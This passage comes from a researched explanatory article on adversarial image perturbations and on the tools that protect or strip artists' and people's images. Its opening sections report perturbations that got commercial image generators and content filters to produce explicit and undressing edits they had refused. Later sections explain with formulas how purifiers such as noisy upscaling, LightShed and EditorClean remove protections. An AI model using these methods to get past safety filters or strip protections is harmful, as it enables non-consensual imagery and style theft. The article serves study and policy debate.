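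The attacks have weaknesses. Models read text well, so the medicine packet needed a perturbation four times as strong as usual, and some changes were visible at high resolution. An assistant that explains its answer may also reveal the attack. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes that the team had perturbed towards a famous model of trainer, but it named the trainer, which an attentive shopper would notice. But a real attacker could test many versions in private and publish only one that works, so a determined attacker would probably achieve higher success rates than those in the table.

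### Content filters

Someone who can fool a content filter can make or post forbidden material. The team took ten explicit pictures that three commercial image generators had all refused to redraw as cartoons, and made 100 perturbed versions that the models would mistake for pictures of toys. The generators accepted 70% to 100% of these versions, depending on the generator and the type of toy. Two commercial detectors of sexual content flagged none of them.

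The cartoons still showed what the original pictures showed. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, this is probably because the part of the system that enforces the rules uses the picture's embedding, which the perturbation has changed, while the part that draws the new picture uses the visible content. The attacker avoids the rule enforcement and still obtains the forbidden picture.

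Two other tests targeted rules that protect particular people. After the scandal over sexual deepfakes, Grok refused to undress women in photos but still accepted such requests for men. When the team perturbed AI-generated pictures of women so that the model would mistake them for men, Grok accepted 81% of the requests. Google's image model refused every request to put a public figure in a new scene, but accepted 86% after the team perturbed the photos so that their embeddings resembled those of invented people.

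These results count against the idea that fragile models help the weak. People use MIRAGE to keep control of their own pictures. It makes a harmless photo look forbidden to a commercial editor, and it works because filters are easy to fool. But someone who wants to use an editor to undress a stranger in a photo benefits from the same weakness. He can perturb a copy of her photo as easily as she can perturb the original, and he can try again if the first attempt fails.

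A filter that nobody could fool would stop him, but it would also stop MIRAGE from working. The woman in the photo would probably gain overall if the filter's rules covered the edits she fears most. She would still lose protection against unwanted edits that the company allows, such as a fake picture of her in an ordinary office. Whether she ends up better off depends on the company's rules, which she didn't write.

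The celebrity test raises the same conflict. A perturbation that stops a chatbot from naming the person in a photo is an attack if that person is a criminal, but a protection if they were photographed in the street by a stalker. GPT and Claude refused to identify anyone, which protects the stalker's victim without a perturbation. A rule like this also covers people who have never heard of perturbations, which no cloaking tool can do, but the company can withdraw it at any time.

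### Robustness as a safety property

Accidents give AI laboratories a further reason to care about robustness. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argues that attacking a model is a good way to estimate the worst it can do. If a determined attacker can't make the model misbehave, it is very unlikely to do so by chance. But if the attacker succeeds easily, good behaviour in ordinary tests is weak evidence that the model will behave well in rare situations. On this view, even a company that expects no attacks should want its models to withstand them.

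According to the same talk, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years, but the best results on a standard set of small pictures had barely improved in the last four. To show how weak a published defence can be, Carlini broke one from a leading security conference by changing one character in its test code, which cut the model's accuracy under attack to about 5%. In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* found that production models were still vulnerable to the basic methods of a decade earlier, and predicted no change in the near future.

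Partial robustness may not help much against a patient attacker. Suppose a model resists 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 20 different versions of a picture has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will work. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but someone who can test pictures privately loses little by trying more.

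Nobody knows how to build a model that can't be fooled, which is a problem for people who think fooled models are unsafe. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest changing the systems around the models. Assistants could describe what they see before they give a verdict, so that people might notice a mismatch. Cameras could attach a cryptographic signature that ties a photo to the device that took it. Platforms could limit how far an assistant's claims about pictures spread and publicise corrections when those claims are false.

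The team also reported its findings to xAI, the company behind Grok, in February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing, but received no reply. In a similar spirit to the team's proposals, Carlini urges people who work on AI safety to choose problems they can solve without first solving adversarial examples, for instance by designing a system so that one misread picture can't cause a disaster. A shopping assistant could ask the customer to confirm a purchase, and a weapon would not let a detector choose a target on its own.

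## Evidence on whether image protections survive removal

Someone who wants to copy a painter's style from protected pictures can first try to remove the protection, a step researchers call purification. The simplest methods blur the picture or save it as a compressed JPEG. Stronger ones add random noise and then use a generative model to rebuild the picture. The imitator chooses a method after the artist has published, but this helps only if some method removes the perturbation without ruining the picture.

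### Adding noise and rebuilding the picture

Write x for the original picture, δ for the perturbation, η for random noise, and R for a model that has learned to recover clean pictures from noisy ones. The imitator computes

x_clean = R(x + δ + η).

The noise hides the perturbation among other small errors. R cannot separate the two, so it replaces both with what clean pictures usually contain in that place. Large features such as a face or a tree stand out from the noise and survive, but the exact pixel values that the perturbation depends on are lost. The noise itself doesn't cancel the perturbation. In a purely linear model, as in the arithmetic example in the first section, random changes would barely affect a computed shift.

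*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) describes two common methods for removing protective perturbations. DiffPure adds a little noise to the whole picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, while GrIDPure works on small squares to preserve the picture's structure. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture.

Shan and colleagues tested whether Glaze survived simpler removal methods in 2023. They added noise to protected art or compressed it, then tried to repair the damage with a denoiser or an upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and fills in detail. Glaze still worked by their standard, which counted poor-quality imitations as successful protection. An imitator therefore has to remove the perturbation and still have pictures good enough to train on.

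### IMPRESS and the Glaze team's reply

IMPRESS, which Bochuan Cao and colleagues presented in 2023, was the first purification method designed to defeat style shields. It uses an image generator's autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. Cao and colleagues noticed that this changes a Glazed picture more than a clean one. Write x_g for the Glazed picture and VAE for the autoencoder. IMPRESS searches for a second perturbation, δ_pur, that

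minimises ‖(x_g + δ_pur) − VAE(x_g + δ_pur)‖², with the visible difference kept below a limit.

The method assumes that a picture the autoencoder can reproduce well has regained its original embedding. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the autoencoder can reproduce many pictures well and the search may stop at the wrong one.

In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the IMPRESS code and raised several objections. Cao and colleagues had mainly tested famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles generators can already imitate. For two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, the imitations still had many flaws after purification. The method also did badly on smooth painting styles, and it blurred unprotected pictures. The original tests used a classifier to check whether an imitation belonged to the right genre, but a classifier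 will still label a very bad cubist picture as cubist.

The reply supported these objections with example pictures and used no independent judges. But a later test by another group supports the complaint about quality. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, ran IMPRESS on images protected by six other protection methods. In every case, the purified images looked less like the originals than the protected images did.

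### Three tools and ten artists

Robert Hönig and three colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind used human judges and included living artists in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They protected pictures by five historical artists and five contemporary ones with Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, each set for maximum protection. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and had it draw ten prompts. They compared five methods of mimicry:

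- **Naive mimicry** fine-tunes the generator with a popular free script and makes no attempt to remove the protection.
- **Gaussian noising** adds random noise to the pictures before fine-tuning.
- **DiffPure** rebuilds the pictures with a newer generator, Stable Diffusion XL.
- **Noisy upscaling** adds noise and then runs the pictures through Stable Diffusion's upscaler.
- **IMPRESS++** is a modified IMPRESS with extra denoising.

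Noisy upscaling adds random noise to pictures before upscaling them. Glaze had resisted an otherwise identical method that compressed the pictures instead of adding noise. The upscaler was trained on pictures with random noise, so it removes noise well but magnifies compression artifacts.

Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of generated pictures. One picture came from a model trained on protected art and the other from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Five raters judged each pair, so an artist's success rate was

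(votes for the picture from protected art) / (10 prompts × 5 raters).

A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked almost perfectly. Raters judged style and picture quality in separate studies, and the team averaged the results.

Noisy upscaling was the most effective removal method, with a median success rate above 40% against each of the three protection tools. Its success rate was similar for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so it didn't depend on the generator having already been trained on the artist's work. This answers the most important objection to IMPRESS.

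Glaze also did worse than expected when nobody tried to remove it. Raters preferred the naive imitation 30% of the time, whereas Glaze's original tests implied a rate of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attributed the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning script, such as its software library and settings. Artists cannot control which script an imitator uses.

Rates of 42% and 43% are still slightly below parity, so noisy upscaling probably leaves some damage. When the team picked the best of four removal methods for each prompt, the imitations beat those from unprotected art. That comparison gives the imitator four attempts against one, but a real imitator can also make several attempts. The figures for single artists are rough, because 50 coin tosses would typically land about 7 points away from 50%.

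### Does removal also destroy the art?

The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly weakened version 1 of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0, but argued that the method destroys much of the art along with the protection. The noise wipes out many of the artist's pixels and the upscaler replaces them with approximations, so an imitator who removes more of the perturbation also removes more of the style. The team said the method does the most damage to faces, textured art and high-contrast art, and less to flat colours and smooth surfaces.

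The ratings only weakly support this argument. If noisy upscaling had kept the general style but ruined the pictures, raters should have scored quality lower than style. The two studies instead gave very similar results. The Glaze team also tested its own version of the method first, and acknowledged that the pictures came out better when it later ran the code that Hönig and colleagues shared.

The argument about differences between styles is better supported. Hönig and colleagues also found that protection varied greatly between artists, with some much safer than the median, but they explained this differently. Removal worked worst for artists whom the generator imitated badly even from unprotected pictures. In many of the cases where all five raters preferred the imitation made from unprotected art, neither imitation matched the artist's style well. Much of these artists' apparent safety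 comes from the generator's limits, which a better generator may not share.

The Glaze team's two replies also differ on how well smooth art is protected. In its reply to IMPRESS, the team found smooth realist and romantic paintings hard to purify, because any small error shows on a smooth surface. In its note on noisy upscaling, it described smooth, flat art as more vulnerable. Both can be true, since IMPRESS adds a second pattern to the picture, while the upscaler paints over Glaze's. But artists can't rely on a resistant style if an imitator can switch methods.

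It is unclear whether artists would have judged the imitations more harshly. Hönig and colleagues wanted artists to rate them, but most of those they approached were reluctant to take part in a study showing the tools' limits. A few agreed that the method had copied their styles.

The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which added what it called short-term tweaks against noisy upscaling. The team published sample pictures but no ratings. *GLEAN* (2024) later trained a removal tool on pictures protected with version 2.1 and reported promising results.

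### LightShed: learning what a shield looks like

Purification by noise needs no knowledge of the shield. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, took advantage of the fact that anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade and run them on pictures of their own. This gave the team matching clean and protected copies to learn from. The project's LightShed page divides the method into detection, reverse engineering and removal. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain how these work:

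1. **Detection.** A trained model takes in a picture x and outputs only its estimate of the perturbation, δ̂. The software measures the estimate's entropy, roughly how varied its values are. If the entropy is above a threshold, the software flags the picture as protected.
2. **Reverse engineering.** The model can make this estimate because its training on examples from the public tools taught it to ignore the picture's content and reproduce the pattern that each tool adds.
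3. **Removal.** The software subtracts the estimate, so that x_clean = x − δ̂.

In tests by Foerster and colleagues, the LightShed filter caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no clean ones. The general-purpose filter in Nightshade's own tests had caught 47%. LightShed's accuracy weakens the case that poisoning will push companies to buy licences.

Foerster and colleagues also reported that LightShed generalises across perturbation techniques, so one model can recognise images perturbed with different tools. Martin and colleagues found that Glaze and Nightshade add regular patterns that follow the main lines of the picture. A model can learn this regularity, which probably explains why LightShed generalises. Applying both tools to one picture made the perturbation easier to detect, although Nightshade's makers recommend this to artists who fear mimicry.

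Recognising a perturbation is easier than removing it, however. A trainer who wants to discard poisoned pictures only has to recognise them, but an imitator needs clean copies. The evidence that LightShed can produce clean copies is weaker than the evidence that it can recognise perturbations, at least for Mist, according to a later comparison.

### Asking an image editor to denoise

Removing an image protection no longer takes a special tool. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with short instructions such as "Denoise the image" in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*. They used four open models and the one behind GPT-4o's image feature, and in the main tests they did not adapt any of the models to a particular protection.

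The eight case studies covered six kinds of protection. UnGANable and Mist are meant to spoil a generator's output. The other four are watermarks or tracing marks, which help an owner identify a picture or show that a model was trained on it. The table shows the main result for each.

| Protection and measure | Before denoising | After denoising |
|---|---|---|
| UnGANable: generator's copy of a face still matches the person | 0% | 77.8% |
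| Mist: classifier puts Van Gogh among its top three guesses for an imitation | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| SIREN: generated pictures that the owner can trace | 100% | 1.6% |
| PRC watermark: pictures in which the mark is detectable | 100% | 25.8% |
| Tree-Ring watermark: the same | 100% | 68.1% |
| VINE watermark: the same | 100% | 87.8% |

Newer and larger models generally removed more of the protection. The method also beat INSIGHT, a specialised tool guided by a photograph of each protected picture. INSIGHT raised the Mist figure to only 48.2%.

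The team tried eight prompts and reported the best one for each case. For UnGANable, the success rate varied from 63% to 78% depending on the prompt. Blurring the photos also reached 63%, so UnGANable was already weak before editing models improved. The Mist test used only 19 Van Gogh pictures, and even after denoising, the classifier's top prediction was Van Gogh for just 4.1% of the imitations. The protection had clearly weakened, but this result doesn't show that the imitations were good.

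Pleimling and colleagues also ran two small user studies, with 15 and 6 participants, on generated pictures of cats. In the first study, participants found pictures made after GPT-4o's denoising more suitable than those made from unprotected images more than 80% of the time. When LightShed was used instead, they favored the pictures made from unprotected images more than 85% of the time. The team concluded that LightShed had failed to remove Mist, even though they used a version trained on Mist.

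But participants also saw no significant difference between pictures from unprotected images and pictures from unpurified Mist images. If Mist had little effect in this test, LightShed may have scored poorly because it damaged the images itself. The test also shows only that GPT-4o produced attractive pictures, not that it removed the protection.

Strong generators are still a problem for the argument that removal must destroy detail, because they replace lost detail with convincing new detail. Face photos processed by GPT-4o got a higher quality score than the originals. An artist could fairly object that the new detail isn't theirs. New detail can improve a cat picture, but it may move an imitation of a painter's work away from the painter's style, which the cat study didn't test.

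### Purifying once, then editing freely

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a picture remains usable after purification. They built a purifier called EditorClean from FLUX, an open model that Pleimling and colleagues also used. They trained it on pairs of pictures, with a noisy copy on the left and the clean original on the right, to produce the right-hand picture. Training used about 2,000 ordinary images, none of them protected, and took four hours on one consumer graphics card. EditorClean purifies a picture in about a minute.

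A test of EditorClean, a purifier that removes image protections, used 2,100 editing tasks on images protected by each of six shields, including PhotoGuard and Mist. The score was the distance between edits of the purified images and edits of the originals, so a lower score means a closer match. For the AdvPaint shield, purification cut the distance from 78.8 to 21.1. Unprotected images put through EditorClean scored 19.3, so the purifier itself caused almost all of the remaining difference. PhotoGuard and Mist retained slightly more protection, with scores of 33.9 and 29.9, but adding more noise before purification lowered both to about 26.

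The style test is closer to what artists worry about. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on work by three artists and used a classifier to check whether the generated pictures matched each artist's genre. The table gives the share that matched.

| Shield | No removal | JPEG compression | GrIDPure | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 9.0% | 66.0% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| Mist | 0.7% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 99.3% |
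| PhotoGuard | 12.3% | 92.3% | 88.3% | 97.7% |
| SDS | 16.7% | 64.7% | 76.7% | 99.7% |
| None | 99.7% | 100% | 94.3% | 98.7% |

The Glaze team's complaint about genre classifiers applies here, since a bad picture can still belong to the right genre. But a second measure, which is sensitive to picture quality, gave a similar result. Lower scores are better on this measure, and purification lowered the score for Mist from 470 to 316, compared with 301 for unprotected art. Purified Mist images also looked closer to the originals than the protected versions did. These results count against the claim that purification has to ruin the art, although the study had no human judges and did not include Glaze.

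Zhao and colleagues attribute the results to a mismatch between models. When a perturbation fails to fool a classifier it wasn't computed for, the classifier labels the image correctly and the perturbation stays in the image. But a generator that isn't fooled redraws the image without the perturbation, so the new copy has no protection against any model, including the one the perturbation was designed for.

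EditorClean also removed most of the effect of three shields that the team computed on Step1X-Edit, an editor of the same modern type as FLUX, so its success doesn't depend on the shield being computed on an older type of generator. When the team uploaded protected images to editors such as ChatGPT and Gemini without purifying them first, the editors still made the requested changes. The team showed examples of this but no success rates, though MIRAGE's developers had also found that older shields did almost nothing against commercial editors.

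An operator can also build resistance into the generator. In a second method, Zhao and colleagues retrained only the encoder. Write E for the original encoder and Ẽ for the new one. Training minimises

‖Ẽ(x + η) − E(x)‖²,

so the new encoder learns to give a noisy picture the embedding of the clean one. This takes about an hour, and it restored editing better than JPEG compression did for most of the shields. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) also presents a hardened encoder and reports that it neutralised Nightshade in a fine-tuning test on 10,000 images, as well as countering PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze during editing. Because the defence is part of the encoder, the operator doesn't need to purify each picture.

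### Why low-frequency patterns look promising

The VINE watermark resisted denoising best in the tests by Pleimling and colleagues. Its makers put it in the picture's low frequencies, which are the gradual changes in colour and brightness across large areas. Compression, blurring and generative rebuilding mainly alter the high frequencies, which are the fine grain and sharp edges, so a low-frequency watermark is more likely to survive. To remove it, a purifier would have to change parts of the picture that it is normally meant to preserve.

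VINE was seriously vulnerable to cropping, however, because most of its pattern sat near the edges of the picture. When Pleimling and colleagues cropped away 0.7% of the picture and enlarged the rest to the original size, the detection rate dropped to 6.6%. Tang and Bharati (2026), in *PREEMPT*, independently found the same weakness. After cropping, reading VINE's hidden message was about as accurate as random guessing, although compression and blurring had hardly affected it. Another watermark, TrustMark, survived cropping perfectly, so not all watermarks have this flaw.

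It is uncertain whether low-frequency perturbations would work for shields. A shield has to mislead a generator that somebody else chooses, whereas a watermark only has to remain readable by a detector that its owner trained. These gradual changes across large areas may also be easier for people to see, especially on the flat colours where Glaze is already most visible. Pleimling and colleagues recommend more research on low-frequency perturbations but haven't built a shield that uses them.

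### Shields designed to survive purification

A protector can include the purifier in the search for a perturbation, to look for one that still works after purification. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable and SIREN. They started with 17 face photos that denoising had already stripped of protection and ran the denoiser after every step of the search. Denoising still defeated the new protection in 83% of cases. With SIREN, it still cut the detection rate from 99% to zero. In both cases, the search stopped making progress soon after they added the denoiser.

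Work on image classifiers is more encouraging for people trying to protect images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed perturbations using one diffusion purifier, averaging over many random draws of noise, and tested them on eight others. The classifier still erred 80.4% of the time on average, although no colour value changed by more than 4 on a 255-step scale, so purifiers evidently share weaknesses. But every test used the same classifier, whereas an artist doesn't know which purifier or generator an imitator will use. Making a classifier give any wrong label is also easier than spoiling every picture a generator might learn to make.

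Tests of ordinary image handling can overstate how well protections work. Tang and Bharati tested four protections, including PhotoGuard and Mist, and found that compression, blurring and cropping left their effect largely intact, as measured by how far the processed picture's embedding remained from the original's. Zhao and colleagues instead tested what a generator learned from compressed pictures, and found that compression alone restored most of its ability to imitate the style. Tang and Bharati treat deliberate purification as a separate question, because someone who compresses a photo to share it usually isn't trying to remove its protection.

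*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, from November 2026, presents PDM, a shield designed to withstand purification. PDM is a generator that protects pictures without running a new search for each one. During part of its training, the software purified each protected picture with a randomly chosen method and rewarded the generator if the protection still worked. Under light purification, PDM kept the strongest protection of all the shields tested, while every older shield except MetaCloak lost most of its effect.

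PDM's own developers ran those tests and chose the purifiers. In a harder, adaptive test, outsiders who know how PDM works would train a removal tool on its output, as Foerster and colleagues did with Nightshade. No image protection from 2026 appears to have survived a published test of that kind. PDM is too new for this to count against it, but Glaze and Mist also resisted the removal methods their developers tried, and outsiders then defeated both by changing a step or using a newer model.

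## Whether imperfect protection still helps the people who use it

Glaze's developers and their critics agree that a skilled imitator can often get past the tool, but disagree about whether artists are better off with it. In its reply to the noisy upscaling attack, the Glaze team compared Glaze to antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which people rely on even though attackers sometimes beat them. The team argued that imitators harm artists every day, so a tool can do a lot of good before someone breaks it, and that artists can then update it and treat their pictures again.

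The team took its critics to be saying that imperfect protection is worse than none, but *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* makes the narrower claim that an insecure tool may convince artists they can safely release work they would otherwise have held back, leaving them worse off. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had made the same point about face photos. So the dispute is mostly about behaviour, particularly how much more people post because they have a tool.

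### How far the spam filter comparison goes

A filter that stops most casual imitators is worth having even if an expert could beat it. Some people who study the weaknesses of these tools agree. Jinghui Chen, who helped develop the IMPRESS attack on Glaze, expects the tools to weaken as AI improves but still called them a "first step" in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*.

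The comparison with a spam filter works less well for pictures that someone has already copied, because a newer version of Glaze can't protect those copies. The junk mail that a spam filter missed yesterday probably wasted only a few seconds of its user's time.

People learn how far to trust a spam filter by seeing the junk it misses, but artists seldom find out that someone has removed the protection from their pictures. Hönig and colleagues pointed out that the tools give artists no way to check how vulnerable they are. Average results don't help much in judging how well a particular picture is protected. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* compared six protection methods and found that protection at a given strength varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between runs with different random seeds. Under one method, two artworks with similar texture and similarly visible changes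 scored 0.95 and 0.02 for protection.

The comparison also suits art better than faces. An illustrator may gain a lot from two years of protection if she sells most of her work in a particular style during those years, but someone hiding her face needs protection for as long as she looks roughly the same.

### Counting exposed pictures

Suppose a woman would post 10 photos without protection but posts 40 because she trusts a tool. Let p be the chance that someone who wants to misuse a photo gets past the protection. Without the tool, 10 photos are exposed. With it, the average number is 40 × p, so she is worse off when

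40 × p > 10, or p > 0.25.

In general, someone who posts n photos without the tool and m with it is worse off once p exceeds n/m.

| Photos posted without the tool | Photos posted with it | Worse off once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Never |
| 8 | 10 | 80% |
| 10 | 40 | 25% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% |

Many people who would misuse a photo won't try to remove its protection, so p is lower than the success rate of the best removal method. If 30% try and 80% of those attempts succeed, p is 0.24, and the woman who posts 40 photos is still slightly better off.

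Posting also has benefits, which this count ignores. Suppose each of the 30 extra photos is worth v to her, and each exposed photo does harm h. She is then worse off only when

h × (40p − 10) > 30v, or p > 0.25 + 0.75 × v/h.

If the benefit of posting an extra photo is a fifth of the harm from an exposed one, the tool can fail up to 40% of the time, rather than 25%, before it leaves the user worse off. An artist who finds clients by posting samples benefits more from each extra post, relative to the harm of exposure, than someone sharing holiday photos, so she can reasonably accept a less reliable tool.

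For face recognition, counting exposed photos can be misleading because one usable photo may be enough to identify someone. A person who would otherwise have posted 10 unprotected photos was already identifiable, so posting 40 cloaked ones can't make identification more certain. But someone who would otherwise have posted nothing takes on a new risk. If each of her 40 cloaks had an independent 5% chance of failing, there would be about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) that at least one would fail. In practice, a model that defeats one cloak tends to defeat the others too, so the risk is closer to 5%, but a failure would tend to expose all 40 photos.

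The tools are likely to help people who would have posted anyway, if they can accept the loss of picture quality. The critics are right about people who would otherwise have stayed offline and whose safety depends on not being found.

### How people use the tools

No study seems to have measured how many more pictures people post because they have a protection tool, but download counts show strong demand. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times by April 2021 and 840,000 times by May 2022, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). A University of Chicago article by Fu put Glaze at 3.75 million downloads in 2024. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) put the combined total for Glaze and Nightshade at more than 8.8 million in June 2025. We can't tell from these figures how many people use the tools, since one person may download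 several versions.

The best survey of artists' habits is *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024). Of 203 artists who share work online, 169 had taken steps to protect themselves from AI, and 71% of those used Glaze. Other common steps were posting less work and posting at lower resolution. Glaze users are probably overrepresented, because two of the six researchers had built Glaze and the team recruited through artists' social circles and professional networks.

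Artists who use Glaze still seem cautious about what they post. Renato Roldan, an artist in the ABC News article, uses Glaze but updates his portfolio less than he used to because "we are super exposed now". Artists also seem willing to use measures they don't fully trust. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 77% of those who had just learned about a way to ask AI companies not to copy their sites doubted that the companies would comply, yet 47% of all the artists were interested in using it or already did. This supports the Glaze team's view that artists understand the protection is imperfect.

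*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) gives an idea of how much work artists hold back. In November 2022 the art site DeviantArt introduced an image generator and by default made its users' art available for training. Digital artists who didn't use AI then published 21% fewer works, relative to the site's craft artists. If a tool brought them back to their old rate, they would post 100 pictures instead of 79 and would be worse off only if p, the chance that a picture's protection fails, exceeded 79%. A skilled imitator may well defeat the protection more often than that, but p also depends on how many imitators try.

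That average does not show that some people withdraw completely. One of the 15 artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* no longer posts art online and shares it only in person. If this artist started posting again because of a protection tool, any successful removal of the protection would cause a loss that staying offline would have prevented.

There is also some evidence that reassurance makes people post more. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* studied two Chinese art platforms and found that artists became less active on the one that launched an image generator and more active on the one that banned AI-generated art. They responded mainly to the platform's apparent attitude to AI rather than to specific features or enforcement. A popular protection tool could similarly encourage posting even if it didn't work.

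For faces, the closest evidence is two user studies in *Face-Off* (2020), which presents another tool for perturbing photos. Privacy-conscious participants were willing to upload perturbed pictures, and the answers were similar when people judged their own photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worried about this group. However, the studies measured what people said they would do, and some participants may already have been posting unprotected photos.

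People who look for advice may still end up trusting these tools too much. BGR recommended Fawkes in early 2026, nearly four years after its last update and about five years after researchers had broken it. BGR warned that the app might not work against newer AI, and suggested that readers test it by uploading a cloaked photo and the original to a chatbot and asking whether they show the same person. This is a poor test because a chatbot might use different cues from a face search engine, and its answer can't show whether the cloak will work against the model a company uses next year.

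### What it costs to remove the protection

Protection that an operator can remove might still deter copying if removing it is expensive enough. EditorClean, one of the purifiers described in the previous section, takes about a minute per picture. Nobody has published the cost of purifying pictures at scale, so the table uses invented but plausible figures: a graphics card that rents for $0.50 an hour, a detector that checks 100 pictures a second, and a collection in which 1% of pictures are protected.

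| Job | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| Clean 20 pictures by one artist | $0.17 |
| Clean every picture in a collection of a billion | $8.3 million |
| Scan the billion and clean only the protected ones | About $85,000 |
| Scan the billion and throw the protected ones away | About $1,400 |

With a good detector, then, each protected picture costs less than a cent to clean. Write L for the price of a licence, c for the cost of cleaning the picture, v for what the operator loses by going without it, and d for the damage from training on it as it is. If only money matters, the operator buys a licence when

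L < the smallest of c, v and d.

If cleaning works, the operator would pay artists less than a cent. Even if cleaning actually cost a hundred times more than estimated, the operator would pay at most about 85 cents, so computing costs alone are unlikely to get artists a decent price.

Protection can deter an operator who has no reliable way to clean or detect protected pictures and can't easily do without them. Nightshade may have met the first condition when it came out, but LightShed can now detect its pictures almost perfectly.

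For someone copying a single artist, effort matters more than money. Removing the protection from 20 pictures takes about 20 minutes, roughly as long as fine-tuning the generator. An imitator who would settle for any attractive fantasy art may choose an unprotected artist to avoid the extra work. That helps the artist who uses the tool but moves the harm to someone else, and it works less well as more artists protect their work. This deterrent does little against a stalker or a rival who wants one particular person's pictures.

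Face recognition companies can retrain their models instead of cleaning photos. If the same rented card could process 1,000 photos a second, running a retrained model on Clearview's 70 billion photos would cost about $10,000.

There is little public evidence of what companies do about protected images. The clearest sign is from early 2021, when Fawkes's developers reported that Microsoft's face recognition service appeared to have trained against the tool, according to BGR. They soon updated Fawkes to counter this. It is not publicly known whether any major developer of image generators filters out or cleans protected art.

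### Asking crawlers to stay away

The main alternative to altering a picture is to stop AI companies from collecting it. A website's owner can request this in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) should not visit. Compliance is voluntary but more common than many artists expect. Liu and colleagues tested crawlers on websites they controlled and found that those collecting training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed the file, while ByteDance's ignored it. Most crawlers that fetch pages to answer a chatbot user's question also ignored it.

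But many artists can't use robots.txt. In the survey, 59% had never heard of it. Most of the 1,182 artists' websites the team checked ran on one of eight hosting services. Of these services, only the paid version of Wix let artists edit the file directly. Squarespace offered a setting to refuse AI crawlers, but just 17% of its artists had turned it on. Carbonmade refused two major crawlers by default on all its artists' sites. A platform's default setting can therefore protect far more people than an option they have to find themselves.

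ArtStation is a popular portfolio site that hosted a fifth of the websites in the study. In September 2026, its new owner, KitBash, announced that protection against AI training would become the default (Plunkett, 2026, *ArtStation Has New Owners*). Artists' reactions mostly ranged from "finally" to "fine, but it's too late", as companies have had years to copy the work already there.

Websites can also block crawlers instead of asking them to leave. Liu and colleagues found that blocking services such as Cloudflare's protected sites better but missed some AI crawlers and couldn't stop Google or Meta from using pages for training.

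Other opt-out signals have achieved less. In October 2024, only 17 of the 10,000 most popular websites used the "noai" tag, which asks companies not to train on a page. *We tested Glaze art cloaking* describes Spawning's service, which passes artists' refusals to AI developers and depends on developers honouring them. The article also argues that people can bypass Glaze, but Spawning sells a competing approach. In June 2026, the actor Cate Blanchett's non-profit launched a registry where people in the United States and the EU can state how AI systems may use their likeness, but it is too new to judge (Dellinger, 2026, *Cate Blanchett Launches 'Human Consent Registry' to Help Protect Your Likeness*).

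European rules may give robots.txt more force. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to respect the file. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

### Licences and lawsuits

Licensing has worked best for large publishers. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular websites dropped their restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to companies that had announced licensing deals, such as Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. These companies could offer huge archives under a single contract, which an independent illustrator can't do. When a platform sells its users' posts, as Reddit and Tumblr have, the users may get nothing.

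Copyright lawsuits have had mixed results. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The company then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, far more than any perturbation is known to have cost an AI company.

The photo agency Getty Images did worse in its British case. It dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain, and in November 2025 the High Court largely rejected the rest of its case against Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. Karla Ortiz and other artists sued Stability in the United States in January 2023, and a judge let their central copyright claims go ahead in August 2024. Even if the artists win, that might not stop mimicry, because copyright protects particular works but not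 a style.

Privacy law has restricted Clearview in a way that no cloak has. Under a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States. The settlement did more for people with uncloaked photos online than Fawkes could, without requiring them to install anything.

Later cases have done less to limit what Clearview collects, and its database kept growing throughout them. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the company €30.5 million in September 2024. In March 2025, a US judge approved a settlement that promised people in the database a share of a 23% stake in Clearview, so their payment depends on the company's success. A British tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the UK regulator had the power to act against Clearview, but the company was still fighting that case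 a year later.

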